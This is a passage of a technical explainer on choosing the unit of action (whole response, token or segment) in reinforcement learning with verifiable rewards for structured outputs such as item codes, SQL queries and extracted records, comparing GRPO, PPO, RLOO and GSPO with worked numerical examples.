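# Choosing the unit of action in reinforcement learning for structured outputs when only the final answer is checked

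## How a model learns from a checked final answer

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scoring procedure grades the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. A language model acts by producing text. When the grade comes from an automatic check against a known answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It became prominent through mathematics, where a checker compares one final number with an answer key. Developers also apply it to structured outputs, which are answers with a fixed form and identifiable parts, such as database queries, product records and catalogue codes.

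A query can name the right table but apply the wrong filter, and a checker that looks only at the finished query returns one verdict for both parts. The training algorithm then has to spread that verdict over both the correct and the incorrect text. The effect on training depends on which stretch of text the algorithm treats as one action.

### Three outputs and one verdict

The smallest example is the semantic ID, a code that some recommender systems give every item in a catalogue. The code is a short sequence of tokens, ordered from coarse to fine. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces in one step, and the model recommends an item by writing its code. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), a code has three tokens, each from a list of 256, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. Items with similar content share their first tokens. Suppose the item that a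 customer chose next has the code 12-200-7.

A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, is longer, and its parts are clauses. To list the customers in Lyon, a model might write:

`SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Lyon'`

The SELECT clause picks the column, FROM picks the table and WHERE filters the rows. A checker can run this query and a reference query on the same database and compare the results.

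The third example is a record with several fields. In *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a model reads press releases about military operations in Afghanistan and must extract a date, a province, a type of event and the number of people detained. For one release, the reference record is 20 February 2011, Kandahar, detention, 3.

An exact-match reward is 1 if the whole answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. (For the query, the reward can compare results instead of text.) The codes 12-200-31 and 90-4-118 both score 0, although the first names an item closely related to the target and the second has nothing in common with it. *SAPO* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this reward for item codes because missing only the last token earns the same reward as missing all three. Likewise, a record that gives 2 detainees instead of 3 scores no better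 than a paragraph of prose with no record in it. The scoring function in *Reward design for RL* instead returns the fraction of correct fields, so the record would get 0.75 and the prose 0.

Exact match still has advantages. It takes little compute, and a model can't earn the reward by getting the easy fields right and guessing the rest. But it depends heavily on the reference answers. In the Afghan data, 197 of 4,822 items spell one province "paktya" where the others have "paktia". Unless the checker treats the spellings as equal, an otherwise perfect record fails because of that one letter.

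### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes the prompt and everything written so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and samples one. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

log π(12, 200, 7 | x) = log π(12 | x) + log π(200 | x, 12) + log π(7 | x, 12, 200)

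Here x is the prompt and π is the policy, which is the model seen as a rule for choosing tokens. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old state with that token appended, so the only randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

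Training aims to raise J, the average reward over the responses that the model samples. The difficulty is that a checker returns a bare number, with no indication of how the model's weights should change to increase it. The policy gradient solves this:

∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

Here ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights, R is the reward of a sampled response, yₜ is its token at position t, and sₜ is the state before that token. Each term ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the change to the weights that would make that token more probable in that state. The formula multiplies these changes by the reward, adds them up, and averages over samples (E).

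The exact gradient of J is a sum over all possible responses, where each term is R times the gradient of that response's probability. There are too many responses to compute this sum directly. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This identity turns the sum into an average over responses the model produces, which a few samples can estimate. R only multiplies each term, so the checker can be any program.

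With rewards of 0 and 1, a failed response contributes nothing to the bare formula because its multiplier is 0. The model learns only from successes, and the estimate varies a great deal from one batch of samples to the next. The usual way to reduce this variation is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward, so that successes get the multiplier 1 − b and failures get −b. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action in question. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and multiplying those changes by b still gives a total of 0.

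The reward minus a suitable baseline estimates the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the model usually does from the same point. The exact definition uses two expectations:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The value V(s) is the expected final reward when the model continues from partial answer s. Q(s, a) is the expected final reward after the model also takes action a. If a model completes the correct code 10% of the time after writing 12, and 40% of the time after writing 12-200, then the token 200 has an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), of 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, even though the checker has not yet scored the answer.

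The algorithm is not given those percentages, so it has to estimate them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this kind of training, does this with a critic, a second model that learns to predict the value of a partial answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for doing without a critic. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires extra memory and compute. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every earlier token when only the last one receives a score.

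### The group as its own baseline

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison. For each prompt the model samples a group of G complete responses, or rollouts, and the checker scores each. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards in the group and std for their standard deviation. GRPO then gives this one number to every token of the rollout, including any written reasoning before the answer. That copying step is called broadcasting.

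Take a group of eight with one success. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The successful rollout gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65 and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general form for 0/1 rewards. If a share p̂ of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and each failure gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). A rare success therefore gets a large push, while a rare failure in a mostly successful group gets an equally large push the other way. (Small differences between implementations are common. Lambert's example code uses a standard-deviation function that by default divides by G − 1 rather than G, which would give about +2.47 and −0.35.)

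Now suppose the eight rollouts are item codes without written reasoning. One is the target, 12-200-7, three are near misses that begin with 12-200, and four have a different first token. Each token of the target gets +2.65 and each token of the other codes gets −0.38, so each near miss pushes down the probability of the tokens 12 and 200, even though both are correct.

This is less harmful than it sounds, because pushes on the same token in the same state add up. The total push on the token 12 is 2.65 − 3 × 0.38 ≈ +1.5, which is still clearly upward. If all seven failures had been near misses, the totals on 12 and on 200 would have been exactly zero, and only the third position would have received a net push. This cancellation requires the rollouts to share their text up to the token being pushed. Once each rollout starts with its own paragraph of reasoning, they no longer share that text,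 and the correct steps in a failed rollout receive only the negative push.

### Groups with nothing to compare

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which makes the advantage 0/0. According to Shen and colleagues, implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, and in both cases the advantage is zero. A uniform group, one whose rollouts all receive the same reward, thus yields no update from the comparison, although the model has used compute to write all eight responses. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, this happens for every prompt whose target item is missing from the candidates.

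How often it happens depends on the chance p that a single rollout succeeds. For independent rollouts, the chance of all successes is p^G and the chance of all failures is (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 83% | nearly 100% |
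| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 99.9% |

At p = 0.01 and G = 8, about 92% of groups are uniform. Larger groups are less likely to be uniform, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but each additional rollout takes more compute.

Structured outputs can easily fall in the upper rows of this table, because under exact match the chances of getting each part right multiply. Suppose a model gets each token of a three-token code right 20% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right. It then gets the whole code right 0.8% of the time, and only about 6% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong codes. If only the first token were checked, 83% of the groups would contain both right and wrong answers.

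In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems, with an exact-match reward and groups of eight. Under plain GRPO, 45.8% of the smaller model's groups in mathematics and 37.2% in logic were mixed, averaged over the run. For the larger model, the shares were 53.4% and 42.8%. Roughly half or more of the sampled groups therefore produced no advantage. These figures show how large the problem can be, but they do not predict its size for queries or item codes, because the tasks had short final answers rather than many-part outputs and the uniform groups include those in which every rollout succeeded.

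### Three places where a unit is chosen

Designing a training algorithm involves choosing a unit, such as a token or a step, in three separate places, and the choices can differ. People often call training "token-level" or "step-level" without saying which choice they mean.

Reward placement is the position in the text where a score enters the calculation. When only the final answer is checked, the natural position is the end. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) writes GRPO's reward this way, giving 1 to the last token of a correct response and 0 to all other tokens. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that scores every reasoning step with a learned model and places a reward at the end of each step. For an item code, the checker could place a reward at each of the three tokens.

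The action unit is the stretch of text that receives a single advantage. Where the reward is placed does not determine its size. PPO can put the whole score at the last token and still compute a different advantage for every token, because the critic's prediction changes as the answer grows. Conversely, a more detailed reward does not necessarily make the unit smaller. Zheng and colleagues consider a reward that counts how many of the three code tokens are right, so that a near miss scores 2 instead of 0. GRPO would still turn that count into one advantage per rollout. In a group of mostly worse codes, the near miss would get a positive advantage, which would apply equally to the wrong third token and the two correct ones.

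*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reasons about a product and then outputs a record of its weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. The checker scores every field, but GRPO adds the field scores into one reward before it compares rollouts. In the paper's example, the model gets the weight and dimensions wrong and foldability right. The rollout's advantage is negative, so training makes the correct foldability answer less likely, along with the reasoning that led to it. Li and colleagues test for such cases by computing an advantage from one field's scores alone and checking whether its sign is opposite to that of the whole rollout's advantage.

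The remaining choice concerns importance ratios and averages. Algorithms often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. The importance ratio ρ corrects for this: it is the probability of the sampled text under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. PPO and GRPO compute it for each token, and each token contributes

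min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

to the objective, where clip limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling. GRPO adds a separate penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

GRPO thus pairs a ratio for each token with an advantage for the whole rollout, which Shen and colleagues call a granularity mismatch. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) removes the mismatch by using one ratio per rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a three-token code has a positive advantage and token ratios of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the token-level rule stops raising the probability of the first token but keeps raising the other two. The geometric mean is about 1.05, so a rollout-level rule with the same ε keeps raising all three.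 When an algorithm takes only one step per batch, as in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped.

Even then, the averaging method affects how much each token counts. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's total by its length before averaging over the group. A token in a failed rollout of 50 tokens then carries a weight of −0.38/50, and a token in a failed rollout of 500 tokens carries a tenth of that, so GRPO penalizes each token less in a longer failure. Lambert describes two later variants of GRPO. DAPO weights all tokens in the batch equally, and Dr. GRPO divides every rollout's total by the same fixed maximum length.

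The combinations look like this, with SAPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, as an example built for item codes:

| Method | Reward placement | Action unit | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | End of the response | Whole rollout | Per token |
| GRPO with step scores | End of each reasoning step | Reasoning step | Per token |
| PPO with a critic | End of the response | Token | Per token |
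| GSPO | End of the response | Whole rollout | Per rollout |
| SAPO | Each token of the item code | One code token and its block of reasoning | Per token |

In the second row, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps, so all tokens in a step have the same advantage. The table omits the small penalty that PPO also commonly subtracts at each token for drift from the reference model.

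### What is one action?

Researchers have tried a great many units; Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, sorts 47 methods of assigning credit by whether they work on tokens, segments, steps, turns of a conversation or whole agents. For structured outputs with a checked final answer, the rival answers are these:

- One action is the whole response, because that is what the checker scores.
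- One action is a single token, because that is the unit in which the model makes its choices.
- One action is a block of several tokens, because, as *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) argues, a reasoning step or a fact is right or wrong only as a whole.
- One action is a part that the checker can verify separately, such as a code token, a field or a clause, together with the reasoning that produced it.

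## The case for treating the whole answer as one action

The basic form of policy-gradient training produces the same update whether a 500-token response counts as one action or as 500. Treating the whole response as one action is therefore no cruder here than treating each token as an action, even though the model makes 500 choices and receives only one reward.

### One update, described twice

The basic form, REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability, as in the formula for ∇J above. Training is on-policy when every update uses responses sampled from the current model. If the whole response y is one action, a sampled response contributes

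R · ∇ log π(y | x)

If each token is an action, token t should answer only for rewards that arrive from position t onward, since it can't affect earlier ones. Call their sum Gₜ. The response then contributes

Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

When only the finished answer earns a reward, that reward comes after every token, so Gₜ = R at every position and R moves outside the per-token policy gradient sum. The rest of the sum equals ∇ log π(y | x), because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The per-token and whole-answer updates are therefore identical on every sample. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, uses this identity to correct an earlier remark that training with many steps has higher variance. With a single final reward, the number of steps is irrelevant. If tokens earn rewards of their own, the whole-answer update is noisier, because it also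 multiplies each token's gradient by rewards that came before it.

The identity doesn't yet explain why a correct token in a failed response should get a bad grade. In the earlier example of item code 12-200-7, the token 200 has an advantage of +0.3 because it raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. If the model starts with 12 in 20% of rollouts and follows it with 200 in 25% of those, its chance of success at the prompt is 2%.

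With a baseline of 0.02, broadcasting gives the token 200 a multiplier of +0.98 when 7 follows and −0.02 when it doesn't, which averages +0.38. Any other token after 12 always leads to failure and gets −0.02. The true advantages are +0.30 and −0.10, so both multipliers are too high by 0.08. Adding the same amount to the multiplier of every possible next token doesn't change the expected gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't. Broadcasting therefore gives the same expected update as exact token advantages would.

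### RLOO and the case against scoring partial answers

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on treating the whole response as a single action that starts from the prompt. The method is for learning from human preferences, where a learned reward model scores each response. The paper argues that modelling partial responses is unnecessary because only full responses get a true score.

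Their method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), applies an estimator from 2019 to language models. It samples several responses to a prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as each one's baseline:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the other rewards in the group

In a group of eight responses with one success, the success gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each failure gets 0 − 1/7 ≈ −0.14. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the estimate stays unbiased. The ordinary group mean would give 0.875 and −0.125, which are the same numbers multiplied by 7/8. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the learning rate absorbs this factor, so Dr. GRPO is practically equivalent to RLOO.

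Ahmadian and colleagues also tested whether a critic helps. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the critic's predictions. At λ = 1, it uses the actual final reward and needs the critic only as a baseline. Lower values replace more of that reward with predictions, which should reduce variance but introduce the critic's errors. In their runs, the reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0. They also compared win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers a model's responses. The λ = 1 version beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% across their models and datasets, and RLOO beat PPO as well. They attribute these results to pretraining, after which the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the variance a critic could reduce is modest.

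These experiments show that a critic is not always necessary, but they were run under easier conditions than exact match. A reward model gives different scores even to two mediocre summaries, so nearly every group contains something to compare. An exact-match checker gives every wrong query a 0, so a group with only wrong queries contains nothing to compare.

Treating the whole answer as one action has other advantages for structured outputs. A developer needs only a program that compares the finished code or runs the finished query. Nobody has to assign a value to a partial query, so there is no proxy reward for the model to exploit. Jang says language-model developers score whole responses mainly because passing a set of tests is a property of the full sequence and per-token rewards are often misspecified. The approach also needs less memory. PPO can require four models at once, but dropping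 the critic and using a program as the checker leaves only the model in training and a fixed reference model. When answers are short, drawing more samples to reduce noise takes little compute. An item code takes three or four decoding steps, but this advantage disappears if the model writes a page of reasoning first.

### Where the two descriptions part

The equivalence holds for plain on-policy REINFORCE, but practical algorithms add several things to it, including a better baseline. When the whole response is the action, the baseline can depend only on the prompt and the other rollouts. If each token is an action instead, the state includes the tokens written so far, so the baseline can be the value of the partial answer. In the example, this baseline would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 once the model had written 12. Both baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged, but an accurate estimate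 of the partial answer's value removes noise that a prompt-level baseline leaves in.

GRPO's division by length also departs from treating the whole answer as one action, because the gradient of log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, not an average. For item codes without reasoning, which all have the same length, the division only rescales the learning rate. It matters once responses contain reasoning and vary in length.

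The largest difference comes from reusing older samples. For a whole response, the exact importance ratio is the product of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable since sampling, the product is about 21,000. If each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004, so a few rollouts can dominate the batch. Token-level correction uses each token's own ratio, which stays near 1, but it treats the partial answers as if the current model had written them. Han and Hu show that the whole-response ratio gives an unbiased gradient of the true average reward J, while the token ratios give an unbiased gradient of a surrogate that approximates J only while the model stays close to the one that sampled the data.

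The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* gives a simple argument that little is lost by using the surrogate. When all token ratios are near 1, their product is close to 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. For example, the product of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9 is 1.17, and the approximation gives 1.2. The post's author initially favoured the whole-response view but later came round to the token-level one.

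Clipping is a reason to treat the whole response as one action. In the example, the excess of 0.08 cancelled because it applied equally to every possible next token. Clipping stops the update for some tokens and not others, so the excess no longer cancels. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, prove that token-level GRPO therefore loses its general guarantee of steady improvement. When the whole response is one action, there is no intermediate state and no such excess. In tasks with a single response, RLOO is still guaranteed to converge to the best policy, as is a clipped whole-response method that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

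### GSPO: correcting whole responses

Alibaba's Qwen team proposed GSPO, the best-known clipped method that treats the whole answer as one action, in 2025. The team argued that an importance ratio is meant to reweight samples from one distribution so that their average matches the average under another, which requires many samples. GRPO draws only one token from each next-token distribution, so a token's ratio cannot correct the distribution and mainly adds noise, as Swift's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)* summarizes the reasoning. The team therefore proposed that the unit of the objective should match the unit of the reward. *Thinkquel* (2025), a paper on generating database code, repeats this rationale.

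The argument goes too far in one respect. One token per state is enough for an estimate that is right on average, as Han and Hu's result for the surrogate shows. The noise is a real problem, however, and GSPO reduces it as follows:

1. It computes advantages as GRPO does.
2. For each rollout it computes the geometric mean of the token ratios, s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|), where π_old is the model that sampled the rollout and |y| is the number of tokens.
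3. It clips s, so that a rollout whose probability has already moved far enough stops contributing altogether.
4. It multiplies the gradient of every token in the rollout by the same s · A / |y|, a form that *HISPO* (2026) writes out.

The exponent in step 2 keeps s on a similar scale for long and short rollouts, so they can share one clipping range. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the exact importance ratio is about 145, but s is 1.01. Because s is not the exact ratio, GSPO loses the unbiased estimate of J that was the theoretical reason for correcting whole responses.

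Qwen compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model, testing it on competition mathematics and programming. GSPO reached better results with the same training compute and kept improving as compute increased. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the network's blocks. After an update, the same text can pass through different blocks, which can sharply change individual token probabilities. GRPO converged properly only when the team recorded the original routing and replayed it while computing the probability ratios. GSPO did not need this, because the probability of the whole response is much steadier.

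GSPO also clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which the team takes as evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. GSPO's count is higher partly because it clips whole rollouts, discarding every token in them.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit comes from the clipping rather than the importance correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same size on mathematics, once with GSPO's ratios as weights and once without them, and kept whole-response clipping in both runs. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This weakens the original argument about matching units, but whole-response clipping is still a useful way to keep training stable.

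GSPO's advantage over GRPO also appears to depend on the model. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for smaller models that are not mixtures of experts. Over seven mathematics benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.7% with GRPO and 39.3% with GSPO, while a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.1% with GRPO and 53.6% with GSPO. A weighted mixture of token-level and sequence-level ratios raised the smaller model's average to 44.3%.

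A developer can treat the whole answer as one action without broadcasting a single advantage to every token. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains search agents with GSPO, describes a variant that keeps the whole-response ratio but accepts a different advantage for each token. When all the advantages in a response are equal, the variant gives the same numbers as GSPO.

### Can final outcomes teach as much as step labels?

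A separate argument for scoring only the whole answer is that labels on every step may add less information than they seem to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps H.

Their method takes a fixed dataset of responses with total rewards only. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the step rewards add up to the observed totals as closely as possible. It then fills in these estimated step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that expects them. With n responses, the error in the estimated average reward of a policy is, up to a constant and with probability at least 1 − δ,

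H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n )

Here M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The responses must be independent samples from one fixed policy. C measures coverage as the largest factor by which the policy in question is more likely than the data-collecting policy to reach some state and take some action there. To guarantee the quality of a policy learned this way, C must be bounded for every policy the algorithm might return.

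Surprisingly, the theorem only requires the data to cover individual steps. A naive analysis would require it to cover entire responses, which can be exponentially harder. This gain is smaller than it looks for a language model that writes token by token, because its state is all the text so far, so covering the last step already means covering the whole response. Learning from step labels typically depends on the same C, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but both guarantees can be weak.

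The polynomial factor also matters, because for a given error the bound on n grows with H³, which is a factor of 27 for three steps and 8,000 for twenty. This is an upper limit, and the n actually required may be much lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels in learning to verify chains of H steps. When no step is redundant, step labels reduce the number of examples by a factor of about H / ln H, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two results are compatible because a factor smaller than H is within the polynomial gap that the first result allows.

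The theorem supports checking only final answers more than it supports broadcasting the verdict, because the algorithm in the proof uses outcomes to estimate what each step contributed and then learns from those estimates. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of step labels probably comes from limitations of current algorithms, and broadcasting may be one of those limitations.

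### An item as a single action

The whole answer is a natural unit in one structured recommendation task. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to plan a path of recommendations that gradually leads a user towards a chosen item, for example from science fiction to a comedy. Each item on the path is a four-token semantic ID. A simulated user supplies the rewards, so there is no reference path to match.

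ProRL computes one advantage per item and applies it to all four of the item's tokens. This is justified because the gradient of an item's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, as stated at the start of this section. There is also a practical reason, which is that the fourth token has no meaning without the first three. The first three describe the item's content, and the fourth only separates items that share them, so two similar items might be 64-8-29-0 and 64-8-29-1.

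The path, by contrast, does not work well as a single action. Its reward splits into a contribution from each item, and ProRL credits each item only with the contributions from its position onward, minus the average for that position. On a film dataset, ProRL raised the target item by 728 places in the simulated user's ranking, while a GRPO-style baseline for the whole path raised it by 285. In the first epoch, the variance of ProRL's advantages was about a quarter of the GRPO version's. This is the exception Jang describes, in which intermediate rewards exist and multiplying every action by the total adds noise. The experiments did not test separate credit for an item's four tokens, so they show that sharing credit within an item is workable but not that it is best.

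### The noise from all the other tokens

The main objection to broadcasting is that being right on average can still mean being very noisy. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, imagine that a rollout's advantage A is the sum of unobserved contributions aₜ from its tokens. The update for token t then splits into two terms:

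aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) + (sum of all other contributions) · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

The first term is the signal, and the second is credit that belongs to other tokens. If 500 tokens made independent contributions of equal variance, the variance of A would be 500 times that of any single contribution. A filler word's probability would rise or fall almost entirely because of the other tokens.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward only at the end, GRPO's advantage cannot depend on a token's position. The advantage therefore shows which rollouts were better but not which tokens within a rollout were responsible, which the paper calls a credit assignment failure. But the theorem describes GRPO's estimate and does not show that the expected gradient is wrong. Tokens can still have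 different true advantages when only the final answer is rewarded. For example, the token 200 has a true advantage of +0.3 after 12.

Averaging addresses the objection. Given the text so far, the contributions of earlier tokens are the same for every choice of token t, so they cancel. The contributions of later tokens vary between rollouts, but their average given token t is the part of the outcome that t makes likely, which its advantage should include. In the item-code example, the multiplier on 200 averages +0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.49. Over 100 occurrences, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.05. The prefix 12-200 appears in only 5% of rollouts, though, so 100 occurrences take about 2,000 rollouts. Training doesn't need that precision at each step, because the errors of many small updates partly cancel, but averaging still takes many rollouts.

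Longer answers make the gradient harder to estimate. Jang notes that the variance of a sum of T token terms contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances. Three tokens give three of each, and 500 tokens give 500 variances and 124,750 covariances. In the worst case, the variance therefore grows with the square of the length, while averaging over N rollouts only divides it by N. This growth is the same whether the response counts as one action or many.

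Structured outputs are partly protected from the worst case of gradient noise. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, sampling that token adds little to the gradient, because ∇ log π is close to zero for a nearly certain choice. Syntax determines much of a query or record, so many of its tokens are nearly certain. Most of the noise then comes from the uncertain choices, which may be few.

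Experiments give the objection partial support. Li, Kang and colleagues estimated how strongly each token influences the final answer and shifted credit towards the influential ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 51.3 with GRPO to 53.7. But two control runs fit poorly with the idea that noise on unimportant tokens holds GRPO back. Multiplying each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1 lowered the average only from 51.3 to 51.1, so substantial extra token-level noise did little harm. Scaling down credit for the less influential tokens without boosting the others lowered the score on one benchmark from 75.8% to 70.1%. The gain came from balancing boosting and suppression, so removing noise doesn't fully explain it.

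### Sharing credit within a set

*CASI* (2026) presents a method for advertising retrieval in which a model produces a set of outputs that earns one reward as a whole. It accepts this section's central claim, that broadcasting this reward gives a valid gradient estimate for the value of the set, but objects that broadcasting does not show what each member added. Its method improves on broadcasting.

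To measure what each member of a set contributes, *CASI* generates and retrieves once, freezes the results, and scores different subsets under the same conditions. It then computes each member's Shapley value, the average amount the member adds over all orders in which the set could be assembled. If two members retrieve the same advertisement, worth 1, each adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each gets 0.5. Scoring each member alone would give both 1, and removing one at a time would give both 0. *CASI* uses the Shapley values to shift credit between members without changing the total.

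Over five training runs, the resulting policies achieved higher set value on held-out auctions than policies trained with broadcasting or with credit for each member alone. In a seven-day test on 10% of live traffic, the main measure of advertiser value was 3.51% higher than under the production system, but the test compared whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing credit. With an alternative evaluator, *CASI* estimated credit no better than the simpler rule that scores each member alone.

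The gain depends on a reward that gives partial credit for an incomplete set, which an exact-match reward does not. If a three-token code earns 1 only when all three tokens are right, every smaller subset of a correct code earns 0, and each token's Shapley value is 1/3. This equal split is equivalent to broadcasting the reward to every token, up to a constant factor. In a wrong code, every subset earns 0, so each token's share is also 0. Dividing credit more finely within a structured answer therefore requires more information, such as the value of a partial answer or a separate check on each part.

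## The case for tokens and short segments as actions

A model writes a database query by picking a column, then a table, then a filter, and perhaps only one of those choices is wrong. If the training algorithm could identify where the chance of success dropped, it could make that choice less likely without changing the others. Supporters of smaller action units argue that an algorithm can estimate where the drop occurs well enough to learn faster.

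### One wrong token in a query

In the per-token decision process, each token is an action and the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far. With a reward only at the end, as Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Segment Policy Optimization*, a token's advantage is simply the change in value that it causes:

A(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the prefix after the token.

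Suppose a model has to list the customers in Lyon and filters on the wrong column, `country` instead of `city`. Before that token, 60% of its possible continuations would have produced the right result. Afterwards only 10% would, such as those that complete the filter as `country = 'France' AND city = 'Lyon'`. The value falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the token's advantage is −0.5.

The table covers the whole query, which fails. For broadcasting, it uses the model's 50% success rate on this prompt as the baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

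| Text added | Value before | Value after | Change in value | Broadcast advantage of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name` | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| `FROM customers WHERE` | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| `country` | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| `= 'Lyon'` | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The wrong token, `country`, gets −0.5 under both methods. Broadcasting also gives −0.5 to every other token, although most of them are fine. If the model had recovered and produced a correct query, broadcasting would have given every token +0.5, including `country`. Using the values, `country` would still have received −0.5, and the text that corrected the query would have received +0.9.

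Exact values wouldn't change the expected update, since broadcasting is right on average. They would remove noise, so training should need fewer rollouts.

Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) apply the same argument to agents in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*. In their example, an agent chooses among three commands that differ only in the last word, and "Walk to kitchen" is correct. Raising the probability of the whole command doesn't determine how much of the increase goes to "kitchen", the only word that matters.

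Wen and colleagues also found a problem with treating tokens as steps. Reinforcement learning often discounts delayed rewards, for example by a factor of 0.95 per step. If each token is a step, the reward that reaches the first token of a 20-token command has shrunk to 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, of its original value. The algorithm then optimizes something other than the quality of whole commands, and the gap grows with the command's length. Wen and colleagues prove that the two objectives match if there is no discounting inside a command. Training on a single checked answer usually involves no discounting, so it avoids the problem.

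### What token rewards would be worth

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning from human preferences, analyzes theoretically how much token-level feedback could save. In its setup, a learner searches for the response to which an expert model assigns the highest probability. Each response has H tokens, with A options for each token. After every attempt, the learner receives either the expert's log-probability for the whole response or a separate log-probability for each token.

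A learner that sees only the total reward has to try all A^H responses, but one that sees a reward for each token can rule out many responses at once. Suppose the best response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ) under the expert. Adding tokens can't raise a response's probability, so once a prefix falls below that threshold, none of its continuations can be the best response. Zhong and colleagues show that A^(ξ+1) or A^H attempts, whichever is smaller, are then enough.

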